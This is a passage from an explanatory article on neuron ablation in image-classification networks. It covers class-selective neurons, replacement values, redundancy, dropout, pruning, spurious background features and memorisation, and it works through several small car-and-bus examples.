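Switching off the neuron with the small, widespread effect lowers overall accuracy more than three times as much as switching off the specialised one. However, the largest drop in accuracy for any single class is a hundred times as large when the specialised neuron is switched off.

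Switching off a neuron that affects only one of 365 classes can't lower overall accuracy by more than 0.27 points, even if the network then gets every image of that class wrong. The drop can be larger for a neuron that affects many classes. A perfectly specialised neuron will therefore look unimportant when measured by overall accuracy, however much its class depends on it.

Morcos and colleagues based their comparison on loss, which has no fixed limit per image, but they too averaged over all the classes, so damage to one class was still diluted. Dilution can't explain everything they found, because it should be weakest with ten classes, where switching off a specialised neuron can lower overall accuracy by up to 10 points, yet the clearest negative correlation came from a ten-class network. Differences between early and late layers probably explain more of that result.

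The two papers therefore agree on most of the facts but disagree about which kind of importance should decide whether selective neurons are worth studying. The bed neuron is worth studying for someone who wants to know why a network mislabels bedrooms, even though its effect on the average is small. But the fact that a network recognises bedrooms less well without this neuron doesn't show that a network needs specialised neurons to recognise them.

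Knowing what a neuron responds to most strongly also leaves much of its effect unexplained. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which class removing a neuron would hurt most, using neurons from three separately trained copies of AlexNet, and tested it on two further copies. The classifier did far better than a blind guess among 365 classes, but it was right only 38% of the time when given each neuron's selectivity for every class, and 39% when given the neuron's match with labelled concepts instead.

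The total size of a filter's weights predicted both the overall damage from switching it off and the largest drop for any single class. A large individual weight doesn't necessarily matter, though. When Chen and colleagues removed weights one at a time, the largest 10% and the most damaging 10% overlapped by at most about a quarter, compared with the tenth expected by chance.

### The neurons behind "ski resort"

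Bau and colleagues took the class-by-class approach further in 2020, in a VGG-16 trained on Places. The four neurons in its last convolutional layer that mattered most for ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them cut accuracy on ski resorts from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to guessing, while accuracy over all 365 classes only fell from 53.3% to 52.6%.

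Bau and colleagues also kept only the top 20 neurons and removed the other 492. Accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7%, but the network could no longer recognise most other classes, and its overall accuracy was 2.1%. Across all classes, removing the 20 most important neurons for a class left an average accuracy of 53.0% on that class, while removing the 492 least important lowered it by an average of only 3.6%. They ranked the neurons on training images and measured the effect of removing them on different images, which avoids the problem with the search by Zhou and colleagues.

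However, the test is only a two-way choice, and snow and mountains are strong evidence for one of the answers. The result doesn't show that 20 neurons could pick out "ski resort" from 365 labels that include other snowy places.

None of the four top neurons detects ski resorts specifically, and snow or trees can be evidence for many kinds of place. Across the layer, Bau and colleagues found that neurons that mattered to many classes matched nameable concepts better than neurons that mattered to one class or none. A neuron can therefore be easy to interpret without being very class-selective, which is another reason not to treat results on class selectivity as results about interpretable neurons.

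### Neurons that matter to many digits, one digit or none

The effects of single removals are much larger in a tiny network. Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network without convolutions to recognise handwritten digits. It had 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it labelled 94.6% of test images correctly. A neuron in such a network gives one number per image instead of a map. These are five of the first-layer neurons they removed:

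| Neuron | Drop in overall accuracy | Digits affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 lose over 80 points each, 6 and 8 about 30 |
| 3 | 25.4 points | many lose, but 5 gains 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 points | mainly 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 points | mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 points | little effect on any |

Meyes and colleagues conclude that some neurons are universally important, some matter only to particular classes and some don't matter at all. "Universally" is a little strong, since even neuron 12 has only a small effect on four of the ten digits. They also say that neuron 19, although easy to interpret, is no more important than other neurons, and that this agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But switching off a neuron that serves one digit in ten can't lower overall accuracy by much more than 10 points, so neuron 19's effect is close to the largest a specialised neuron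 could have.

Removing three other neurons had as little effect as removing neuron 6. The incoming weights of all four had barely changed from their random starting values during training. Meyes and colleagues then trained 20 more networks and found that, in general, the more a neuron's weights had changed in training, the more damage its removal did.

Meyes and colleagues also tested a large convolutional network, VGG-19, but they removed groups of similar filters, between 1% and 25% of a layer at a time. The damage varied greatly between layers, and some layers mattered much more to certain classes than to others. This shows that groups of filters can be specialised in a large network. The three kinds of single neuron were found only in the digit network, where each neuron makes up a twentieth of its layer.

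### Training networks to be more or less selective

Ablating a neuron can show that a network relies on it, but not that the network had to develop a neuron like it. Sawing a leg off a four-legged table may make it fall over, even though a table built with three legs can stand. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, made this objection to all the single-neuron experiments, including Morcos's own earlier one. They added that other neurons may compensate for the missing one, so a small effect doesn't prove that what the neuron detects is unimportant. This seems to have mattered in a study they cite, in which Amjad and colleagues (2018) found that selectivity looked unimportant when they removed neurons individually but beneficial when they removed them cumulatively.

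Leavitt and Morcos changed the training instead. They added a term to the loss:

loss = usual loss − α × average selectivity

Training lowers the loss, so a positive α rewards the network for having selective neurons and a negative α penalises it. If α is zero, training proceeds as usual. The experiment used 20 trained networks for each setting.

ResNet18 trained normally on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6%. With α at −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.6%. With α at −3, selectivity fell to 0.12 and accuracy returned to its original level. Reducing selectivity below about 0.10 lowered accuracy by increasing amounts. On CIFAR-10, a 20-layer ResNet lost no accuracy when its selectivity fell by a factor of about 2.5, and only about 2 percentage points when it fell by a factor of 20.

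Raising selectivity made networks less accurate. ResNet18's accuracy fell even at the smallest positive α tested, and was about 25% when α was 5. Leavitt and Morcos ruled out the explanation that most neurons had become silent most of the time, because most still responded to at least 80% of images at a setting that already hurt accuracy.

A network trained with the penalty could still be selective through combinations of neurons. No single neuron would respond mainly to bedrooms, but a weighted mixture of several would, and the next layer could use that mixture just as easily. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective mixture in each layer. Its selectivity also fell as the penalty grew, so the networks hadn't simply moved all of their selectivity into mixtures. In the last two convolutional layers, though, the most selective mixture was about as selective as before. Those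 layers are closest to the output, where class information has to be easy to read, and most of the striking single-neuron cases come from them.

The experiment is good evidence that networks can classify small images well without very class-selective neurons. The bed neuron still matters in an ordinarily trained AlexNet, which does worse on bedrooms without it. Leavitt and Morcos report overall accuracy, which can hide losses in single classes, and they again measured selectivity for classes rather than for features such as snow.

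Other results also suggest that training determines how much a network depends on single neurons. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of AlexNet with a random half of its fifth-layer neurons off at any moment. Removing one of those neurons from the finished network did much less damage to the class it affected most than in the ordinary version. But removing fourth-layer neurons did more damage, so the dependence had partly moved there, and the network's accuracy was 2% lower. Meyes and colleagues removed a quarter of the filters from either of the two most important layers of VGG-19. After one more pass through the training images, the network's top-five accuracy, which is how often the correct label is among its five highest-ranked answers, was within a percentage point of the original.

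### What to put in the neuron's place

Morcos and colleagues removed neurons cumulatively from networks trained on CIFAR-10, fixing them either at zero or at their average activation, the two usual replacement values. Fixing them at the average did more damage, although it is meant to be the gentler choice.

They don't explain this in detail, but the rectifier may be the reason. Suppose a neuron outputs 10 on one image in ten and 0 on the rest, for an average of 1. Fixing it at zero changes its output on only one image in ten, whereas fixing it at 1 changes its output on all ten and gives it an activation it never has in normal use. If an experimenter fixes hundreds of neurons at their averages, the network processes every image as if it contained faint traces of hundreds of features that aren't there.

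In language models the usual finding is the reverse. The 2024 paper *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* calls setting a component to zero more "aggressive" than setting it to its average. In a transformer, the design these models use, each component adds its output to a running total that all later components read. If a component always adds roughly the same amount, setting it to zero removes that amount and can disrupt later components that have nothing to do with the feature under test. The paper also reports that its reduced models needed more components to perform well when the rest were fixed at zero instead of at their average.

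*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes zero as an arbitrary value to the model, so setting a neuron's output to zero isn't inherently neutral. Zero is a common output for a rectified neuron that is often inactive, but it may be an unusual one for a neuron that is nearly always active.

Another proposed replacement, called resampling, is the activation the neuron had on a different, randomly chosen image. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) also tests a constant chosen to minimise the model's loss, so that as little of the remaining damage as possible comes from a poor choice of constant rather than from losing the neuron's information.

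No choice of replacement value removes the problem entirely, because a value can be normal for the neuron and still not fit the rest of the image. If the bed neuron is at zero while other neurons respond to pillows, a headboard and a bedside lamp, the later layers receive a combination that was rare in training. Resampling has the same weakness, since it may put a strong snow signal into a picture of a kitchen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that a wide range of interventions push activation patterns outside their natural range. This can be harmless, but sometimes the unnatural state activates routes through the network that ordinary images don't use, and an experiment can then appear to confirm a wrong explanation.

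Switching off a neuron puts the network in an unfamiliar state, so the exact size of a drop in accuracy may be unreliable. But general disruption is unlikely to explain the bed and waterfall cases, because it gives no reason why removing the bed neuron should hurt recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels in particular. Removing a random blend of neurons also creates an unfamiliar state, but it did less damage to the worst-hit class than removing a single neuron did.

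### Tests on newer networks

Most of the single-neuron evidence dates from 2018 to 2020 and comes from designs already established by then. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They removed 2,720 channels, one at a time and without retraining, from ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a compact network.

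One study measured a channel's relevance by how closely its activation followed the margin between the score of the right label and that of its nearest rival. Relevance alone did not determine how much damage removing a channel did, partly because other channels in the layer could often supply the missing signal. The study describes these single-channel effects as modest. The difference between relevance and replaceability was clearer when the researchers removed many channels to make a network smaller. Choosing the most replaceable channels kept between 6.6 and 10.1 points more accuracy, depending on the network, than choosing those least relevant to the task.

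This agrees with Morcos and colleagues' finding that what a neuron indicates about the class is a poor guide to the average damage from switching it off. Safaai and colleagues also measured the damage from switching off single channels as a rise in loss over all classes, so their result can't confirm or refute the large drops in accuracy on single classes that Zhou and colleagues found.

More recent studies of class-specific damage have mostly removed larger parts of a network than a single neuron. In a vision transformer, Melander and colleagues removed features linked to one class, which they had extracted with a sparse autoencoder. This impaired recognition of that class more than recognition of a randomly chosen class. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) reports a similar result for a sound-classification network. Switching off 26 neurons that responded specifically to classical music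 and jazz affected music classification more than switching off random neurons did.

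## Why does losing a neuron so often change nothing?

In the car and bus example, removing the wheel detector W changes two answers. Removing L or Y alone changes none, so an experimenter who removed one neuron at a time would class both as redundant on every test image. Image 3, the long yellow bus, shows why that would be a mistake:

| Neurons off | Car score | Bus score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
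| None | 2 | 4.2 | bus |
| L | 2 | 2.2 | bus |
| Y | 2 | 3 | bus |
| L and Y | 2 | 1 | car |

Either L or Y is enough for the network to rank "bus" first. If both are removed, it classifies the bus as a car, and overall accuracy falls from two thirds to one third.

Removing neurons one at a time can't reveal which ones matter jointly, and testing every group is impractical. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million groups of three. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) describes the computation needed to search for redundancy among groups as combinatorially large. A greedy search, like the one Zhou and colleagues used for each class, is practical because it tries only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

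### A wide lead and several kinds of evidence

L detects length and Y detects colour, but both happen to support the same label. On image 3, L adds 2 to the bus score and Y adds 1.2. "Bus" leads by 2.2, so it stays ahead if the network loses either contribution, but not if it loses both.

This kind of backup depends on the picture. Suppose the test set also had a long white bus (W = 1, L = 1, Y = 0). Its bus score would be 3 and its car score 2. With L off, the bus score would drop to 1 and the answer would be "car", because the picture has no yellow paint to make up for the missing evidence.

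### Near-duplicate neurons

A network may also have two neurons that detect almost the same thing. Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, paired up similar channels in a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that many were correlated. They connect this to a tendency of ordinary training to prefer solutions with small weights. If the penalty on a weight is its square, one weight of 2 adds 4 to the total, while two weights of 1 add only 2 and have the same effect when both neurons give the same output. The penalty therefore favours sharing, although Wang and colleagues note that a preference for small weights doesn't directly force neurons to be alike. Extra width adds to the duplication. *Unit Impulse Response as an Explainer of Redundancy* (2019) reports more filters with similar responses in a widened version of LeNet-5,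 an early convolutional network, than in the original.

A neuron that duplicates others does not always make up for their loss. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) distinguish two properties. They call a neuron *prunable* if removing it barely changes the network's output, which is close to what "redundant" has meant so far. They call it *redundant* if its activations are a weighted mixture of those of other neurons in its layer.

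A neuron can have an exact copy and still not be safe to remove. Suppose two identical wheel detectors both output W, but one has a weight of 6 to "car" and the other has a weight of −4. Together they add 2W to the car score, the same as a single detector with a weight of 2. If W is 1, removing the first detector changes their contribution from 2 to −4, and removing the second changes it from 2 to 6. A neuron that detects something no other neuron does is still safe to remove if all its outgoing weights are zero.

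Casper and colleagues also trained networks at widths from a quarter to four times the usual. With two exceptions, each doubling of the width more than doubled the number of prunable neurons and the number of redundant ones. Which property grew faster depended partly on how they drew the random starting weights, with more of one tending to mean less of the other. Networks that memorised random labels developed such neurons too, so their presence is no proof that a network has learned something general. (For the prunable count, they treated every position in a map as a separate neuron, so those figures don't translate directly into channels.)

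### Later layers that absorb the loss

Sometimes the effect of losing a neuron disappears before it reaches the scores. As with the upside-down car, a later neuron's total may be negative with or without the lost neuron's contribution, so the rectifier outputs 0 either way. Max pooling can have the same effect. In the square holding 1, 1, 5 and 6, losing an earlier neuron might turn the 5 into a 0, but the pooled value would still be 6.

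The damage from losing a neuron can't depend only on how many later layers can absorb it. If it did, the damage would keep changing from one layer to the next, but *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reports that it levelled off across the third to fifth convolutional layers. The study suggests that neurons in higher layers also receive overlapping information from many neurons below, whereas the first layer has only the pixels.

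An experimenter can tell these causes apart by following the change through the network. If the class scores change but the answer doesn't, the top class had a wide enough lead to stay ahead. If the next layer's activations change but the scores don't, later layers kept the change from reaching the scores. Duplicates and neurons that detect different evidence look alike on a single picture. Over many pictures, though, duplicates rise and fall together, while L responds without Y whenever a long bus isn't yellow.

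### Deleting whole layers

Some networks can lose far more than a neuron with little effect. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted entire layers from two networks trained to classify CIFAR-10 pictures, without retraining them afterwards. The networks were a 15-layer version of VGG and a 110-layer residual network, or ResNet, made of 54 blocks of layers. Deleting any one layer of VGG reduced it to guessing, but deleting one block of the ResNet made no noticeable difference, except at the few blocks that shrink the maps, where the damage was modest.

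The difference comes from skip connections. A VGG layer replaces its input with something new. A ResNet block computes a correction and adds it to its input:

y_i = y_{i−1} + f_i(y_{i−1})

where y_{i−1} is the stack of maps that enters block i and f_i is what the block's layers compute. The skip connection carries y_{i−1} forward unchanged, so deleting the block removes only the correction. In VGG, the seventh channel of one layer has nothing to do with the seventh channel of the next, so if the layer between them and the rest disappears, later filters receive maps that their weights don't fit. In a ResNet, successive blocks add to the same channels, and the later blocks receive roughly what they received in training.

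Veit and colleagues describe a residual network as a collection of routes. A picture's information can pass through each block or skip it, so three blocks give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 routes, and deleting one block leaves four. VGG has only one route through its layers, so deleting any layer breaks it.

The backup has limits. With ten of the 54 blocks deleted, the ResNet was wrong about 20% of the time, compared with 6.1% when intact. That is about three times as many mistakes, though Veit and colleagues call it a slight drop. With 20 blocks deleted, performance fell severely.

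They explain the gradual decline by the length of the routes. In training, nearly all of the signal that adjusts the first layer's weights came through routes of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all routes. The share of routes through x blocks that survives when d of n blocks disappear is

C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks from n. For ten deletions out of 54, that comes to 34% of the five-block routes and 1.5% of the 17-block routes, but only 0.04% of the 27-block routes, the most common length. Veit and colleagues then trained a new network with a random 23 blocks in use at each step, so that it learned mostly through short routes. Its error was 5.96%, no worse than the original's.

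The word "ensemble" in their title means a group of separate networks whose predictions are combined. The comparison is loose because the routes share weights and are learned together. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) offers some support. In it, a 14-layer network with ten corrections side by side in each block had an error of 6.42%, about the same as 110-layer networks with as many weights. This shows that shallow routes can be enough for the task, but not that a deep ResNet relies on them. In *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016), Littwin and Wolf argue that the mix of routes starts out mostly shallow and becomes deeper during training.

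None of this makes single channels in a ResNet dispensable. Deleting a block leaves intact what earlier blocks added to a channel, whereas setting that channel to zero after the residual addition removes all their contributions at once.

### Training with neurons missing

Dropout is a training method that makes it useful for neurons to back each other up. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, switched off each neuron in chosen layers with a probability of one half, with a new random selection each time the network saw a training picture. A neuron that helps only when several particular others are present will often be without them, so training favours neurons that are useful in many different combinations.

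The bus example shows the pressure this creates. Suppose L and Y each had a weight of 0.8 to "bus". The bus score on image 3 would be 1 + 0.8 + 0.96 = 2.76, still ahead of "car" at 2. Now consider the four equally likely cases in which dropout leaves W on:

| Neurons left on | Bus score, weights of 0.8 | Bus score, original weights |
|---|---|---|
| W, L and Y | 2.76 | 4.2 |
| W and L | 1.8 | 3 |
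| W and Y | 1.96 | 2.2 |
| W | 1 | 1 |

"Car" scores 2 in every row. The network is wrong in three of the four cases with the smaller weights, and in one with the original weights. Dropout penalises the extra mistakes made with the smaller weights, which pushes the weights up until either L or Y is enough on its own. Ordinary training also pushes the weights up, because a wider lead lowers the loss, but it never runs the network with L or Y missing.

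After training with dropout, Hinton and colleagues used all the neurons and halved their outgoing weights, since twice as many were on as during training. This approximates an average over a huge number of networks, one for each possible selection of neurons. Dropout cut the error from 48.6% to 42.4% on ImageNet and from 16.6% to 15.6% on CIFAR-10. In both cases they applied it to a layer after the convolutions, so any effect on the filters was indirect.

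Better accuracy doesn't prove that backup increased. Zhou and colleagues' version of AlexNet with dropout in its fifth layer became less dependent on single neurons in that layer, but more dependent on those in the fourth. Casper and colleagues found that dropout had only a modest effect on how quickly the number of prunable and redundant neurons grew as networks got wider. Veit and colleagues found that a related method, which skips random blocks during training, made their ResNet only slightly more resistant to deletion. Dropout encourages backup, but much of the backup in these networks arises without it.

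### How much can be cut away?

Engineers prune networks, permanently removing parts to make them smaller and faster. Their results provide much evidence of redundancy, but interpreting it requires knowing whether they removed filters or single weights, and whether they trained the network further.

With further training, networks can lose many filters and keep most of their accuracy. *Dynamic Sensitivity Filter Pruning using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning For DCNN's* (2025) reports that an AlexNet for CIFAR-10 kept 98.24% of its original accuracy at a filter-pruning rate of 70%, though it also kept 5.8 million of its 6.98 million weights. It was trained for 300 more passes through the training images, with the intact network as its teacher. *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration* (2025) reports that filter pruning cut a ResNet-50's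 arithmetic by 42.3% and lowered its top-five accuracy on ImageNet by 0.33 points.

In a less favourable result, *PruneX* (2025), a system that prunes during training, lowered ResNet-152's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.96% to 81.39% when it removed 50% of the channels. Removing 20% lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. Individual weights are easier to remove without losing accuracy than whole filters. *Principled Approximation Methods for Efficient and Scalable Deep Learning* (2025) lists versions of ResNet-50 that classified about 74% of ImageNet pictures correctly after losing 90% of their weights and being trained further.

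Without that training, heavy pruning can destroy a network. In *How Sparsity Allocation Shapes Label-Free Post-Pruning Recoverability* (2026), a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, lost 92.5% of its weights. Its accuracy fell to 1.00%, the same as guessing. Re-measuring the means and variances used in batch normalisation raised accuracy to 4.70%, and a more thorough repair raised it to 25.96%, both without labels. So part of the collapse came from activations on the wrong scale, and the surviving weights still held information that the damaged network couldn't use.

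Experiments with merging suggest that removed filters may hold useful information too. If one neuron's weights and bias are exactly double another's, its output is always double, even after the rectifier. An engineer can delete the larger neuron and add twice its outgoing weights to those of the smaller one without changing any later activation. Real neurons match only roughly, but *Neuron Merging* (2020) used this idea to remove 64% of VGG-16's weights and still score 93.16% on CIFAR-10, with no further training.

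Saukh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cut Less, Fold More*, compared merging with deletion in more than 1,000 trained networks, 842 of them convolutional. Deletion replaces a filter's weights with zeros, while merging replaces the weights of similar filters with their average. For n filters with weights w_i and average μ,

Σ |w_i − μ|² = Σ |w_i|² − n|μ|²

so the average is never further from the original weights than zero is. Take two filters with one weight each, 3 and 5. Replacing both with zero gives a squared error of 9 + 25 = 34, while replacing both with 4 gives 1 + 1 = 2. If the weights were 3 and −3, merging would gain nothing.

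The formula concerns distances between weights, which don't guarantee accuracy, but the experimental results were mostly consistent with it. At equal size, merged networks were usually more accurate than networks that had lost their smallest filters, especially when Saukh and colleagues removed many filters. The advantage remained after one to five further passes through the training images, but it shrank, and sometimes reversed, with light compression or certain training settings. These results suggest that the deleted filters held something useful, because averaging them in should not have helped so consistently otherwise.

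### Are the largest weights the important ones?

Many pruning methods remove the smallest weights first, on the assumption that small weights are unimportant. Chen and colleagues tested that assumption in LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using CIFAR-10 and Mini-ImageNet, a set of 60,000 pictures in 100 classes. They use "neuron" to mean a single weight rather than a filter.

In their first experiment, they ranked the weights by size, ignoring the sign, and again by how much accuracy fell when they set each one to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by about a quarter at most. Chance would give an overlap of a tenth, so size is only a weak clue to importance. Chen and colleagues warn that in a large network the effect of one weight is close to noise, which makes the ranking by accuracy unreliable for the ResNets and would itself reduce the overlap.

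The largest weights clearly mattered as a group. Adding the same small amount to each weight in the top tenth lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 points, compared with 6 points for a random tenth and 1 point for the smallest tenth. Dividing the weights instead produced drops of 79 points versus 3, but division changes large weights more than small ones, so addition is the fairer test.

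In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero, held them there, and trained the remaining weights for 20 more passes. The networks recovered unless the tenth removed was the one with the largest weights. In that case, Chen and colleagues say in their summary, accuracy stayed 10–20% below the original. But in their detailed results, the ResNets on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10% accuracy, the level of guessing, and stayed there. The summary and the detailed results conflict, and the paper gives no error margins, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

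When Chen and colleagues divided the largest tenth of the weights into narrower bands, they traced the lasting damage in the ResNets to a narrow band around the top 0.1% of all weights. The networks recovered almost fully from losing other bands within that tenth. The researchers acknowledge that some of the failure after removing the full tenth may reflect lost capacity rather than anything special about those weights.

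### Dispensable and unused

If a network recovers when retrained after pruning, it can learn the task without the missing parts, but those parts may still have been contributing before they were removed. Meyes and colleagues removed about 80% of the filters from VGG-19's most important layers, and retraining brought accuracy back to within 4 points of the original. Before retraining, however, removing far fewer filters from those layers did serious damage.

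A network can use features even when they overlap. *Exploiting the Redundancy in Convolutional Filters for Parameter Reduction* (2019) describes networks trained with a penalty on similar filters. Their accuracy fell when nothing replaced the overlap that the penalty suppressed.

Without L, the long white bus and the car on image 1 both give W = 1 and Y = 0, so retraining only the last layer could not separate them. Training would have to change the earlier layers until W or Y also responded to length. The retrained network might then label every picture as well as before, but only after relearning to detect what L detected.

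## How can a neuron make recognition worse?

Removing a neuron sometimes corrects a mistake. For example, the car and bus network recognises the short bus once its wheel detector W is removed. W correctly detects the bus's wheels, but wheels count more towards "car" than towards "bus".

A neuron, or even a whole layer, can also make recognition worse by lowering the score of the right label in an unusual picture, responding to the background instead of the object, or responding to a detail from a training picture that is irrelevant in a new one.

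### Evidence for two labels at once

Most features occur in more than one kind of object, so a neuron that detects one feature usually supports several labels to different degrees. Zhou and colleagues removed a neuron that responds to wheels from the ImageNet version of AlexNet, and the three classes that lost the most accuracy were all objects with wheels as an important part. If the neuron supports all three classes, then for a picture of any one of them it also supports the two wrong ones.

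*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes a similar overlap in InceptionV1, the network with the curve and dog-head circuits. An activation atlas is a map of the activations that a layer commonly produces. The researchers ran a million ImageNet pictures through the network and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these so that similar ones were close together, divided the layout into a grid and averaged the activations in each cell. They estimated how strongly each average supported each label by multiplying activations by gradients.

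In one of the middle layers, the activations that support "fireboat" correspond to windows, cranes and water. But the window activations support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". So when the picture shows a fireboat, the neurons that detect its windows push the network towards the wrong label, and other evidence, such as the water, has to outweigh them. In a close-up with little water, the windows might be enough to make the network answer "streetcar".

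### Inhibition in an unusual picture

InceptionV1's car detector has negative weights for wheels in the upper part of its patch. In the invented version with simple weights, these weights lowered the detector's output from 2 to 1 for a car in long grass with a bicycle on its roof. Suppose that this output is the car score and that another label, unaffected by wheels, scores 1.5. The network then gets the picture wrong, but would get it right if the wheel neuron were switched off.

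This kind of inhibition works well as long as wheels rarely appear above a car. Olah and colleagues read the negative weights directly from the network, but they did not count how often such weights caused a wrong answer. Class accuracy would seldom reveal these cases, because the wheel neuron also helps the network recognise ordinary cars, which are much more common than cars with bicycles on top.

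### Neurons that respond to the background

Many pictures of ducks also show water, so a neuron that responds to water can help a network recognise ducks. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, call a feature *core* for a class if it is always part of the object, and *spurious* if it tends to occur with the object without being part of it, as water does with ducks.

To find spurious features, the researchers used a ResNet-50 trained on deliberately distorted pictures, because neurons in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they selected the five neurons in the last layer before the class scores that contributed most to the class, measured by average activation times weight. For each pairing of neuron and class, five paid workers looked at the five pictures that activated the neuron most, out of those the network had assigned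 to the class. The regions responsible were highlighted, and the workers decided whether the neuron was responding to the main object, a separate object or the background.

The highlighting was sometimes ambiguous. For one neuron, it covered both a cougar and some wires. Singla and Feizi therefore also showed the workers pictures altered to increase the neuron's activation. In this case, the alteration made clear that the neuron was responding to the wires.

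Most of the workers chose a separate object or the background for 160 of the 1,160 pairings, and the neurons in those pairings were counted as spurious for the class. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious neuron, and all five were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt". Singla and Feizi had picked the classes partly because networks did especially well or badly on them, so the sample wasn't typical. But *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the study to all 1,000 classes and found a similar share, 630 of 5,000 pairings. At least one neuron was spurious in 357 of the classes, and all five were spurious in 15.

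Singla and Feizi then tested ordinary networks by adding random noise to the regions that the neurons responded to. A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of their pictures of drakes (male ducks). Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on any of the core regions, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. Drakes are an extreme case, and across all the classes, noise on core regions lowered accuracy about as much as noise on spurious regions in each of the four networks tested. Singla and Feizi find this unsurprising, since ordinary training doesn't include information about which part of the picture is the object.

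These results show that networks rely on backgrounds, but not that background neurons do harm. Accuracy fell when noise disrupted the water, so the water had helped the network recognise those drakes. The noise also affected every neuron that responded to that region, so the experiment can't measure the effect of any single neuron.

A background neuron can make recognition worse only if it is active in a picture of something other than the object it supports. Singla and Feizi mention a network that learned to associate cows with green pastures and failed to recognise cows on sandy beaches. A neuron that detects pasture would output roughly zero on the beach, so switching it off would change almost nothing. Any harm would have to come from another neuron, perhaps one that responds to sand and supports "camel". Singla and Feizi also found background neurons that two classes share. Tree branches,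 for example, are evidence for both the titi, a monkey, and the junco, a bird.

A clearer case of harm comes from work on activation atlases by OpenAI and Google researchers. An atlas comparing frying pans with woks showed that the network distinguished them partly by shape, but also treated noodles as evidence for "wok". Adding noodles to the corner of a picture of a frying pan fooled the network 45% of the time. The pan itself hadn't changed, so the noodles most likely activated neurons that supported the wrong label. But the 45% figure measures the combined effect of all those neurons, and one of them alone might do much less.

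### Details memorised from training pictures

Suppose one training picture of a bus is mislabelled "car", and a reflection in its windscreen appears in no other training picture. A neuron that detects the reflection and raises the score for "car" lowers the loss on that picture. If a similar reflection appears on a bus in a new picture, the neuron raises the score for "car" again, which makes the network less likely to recognise the bus.

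*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) looked for the neurons responsible for memorised pictures, including mislabelled ones. For more than 90% of the memorised pictures, fewer than ten neurons were responsible for the memorised answer. These neurons were scattered over many layers. Removing the neurons behind a mislabelled picture usually reduced accuracy on other pictures less than removing the neurons behind a correctly labelled one, with an average difference of 10%.

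So memorisation can depend on a few neurons that do relatively little for other pictures. That makes the windscreen example plausible, but such neurons don't necessarily make the network misidentify those other pictures. To show harm, researchers would need to find new pictures that the network identifies correctly only after those neurons are removed.

### Why training keeps harmful neurons

Training lowers the average loss over all the training pictures:

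L = (1/N) Σ ℓ_i

where N is the number of pictures and ℓ_i is the loss on picture i, usually −ln p, with p the probability that the network gives the right label. The average benefit of a neuron is

B = (1/N) Σ (ℓ_i without the neuron − ℓ_i with it)

B can be positive even if some terms in the sum are negative. For example, a neuron can make recognition worse on rare pictures but help so much on common ones that B is still positive.

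Suppose the car and bus network has 100 training pictures. Sixty are identical to image 1, the car, ten to image 2, the short bus, and thirty to image 3, the long yellow bus. With two labels, p = 1/(1 + e^−m), where m is the right label's score minus the wrong one's. The losses are:

| Picture | Number | Loss with W | Loss without W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 60 | 0.44 | 0.91 |
| Short bus | 10 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
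| Long yellow bus | 30 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Average over all 100 | | 0.37 | 0.60 |

W raises the loss on all 40 buses and causes the network to get 10 of them wrong. But it lowers the loss on the 60 cars by more, so the average loss is much lower with W. If the set had 30 cars, 40 short buses and 30 long ones, W would raise the average loss from 0.43 to 0.48.

Training makes small changes to all the weights rather than keeping or removing whole neurons. Raising the weight from L, the length detector, to "bus" from 2 to 3 would correct the network's ten errors on short buses, so it would get all 100 pictures right. But this would slightly raise the average loss, which training is meant to reduce, from 0.374 to 0.380, because "car" would lead by only 0.4 instead of 0.6 on the sixty pictures of cars.

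This depends on the size of the weights. If all of them were four times as large, the network with no mistakes would have the lower loss, 0.147 against 0.169. But training often penalises large weights and stops after a limited time. The example also has only three neurons. A larger network could learn another feature of short buses, and would be more likely to do so if short buses were common.

### Sorting neurons by their effect on one class

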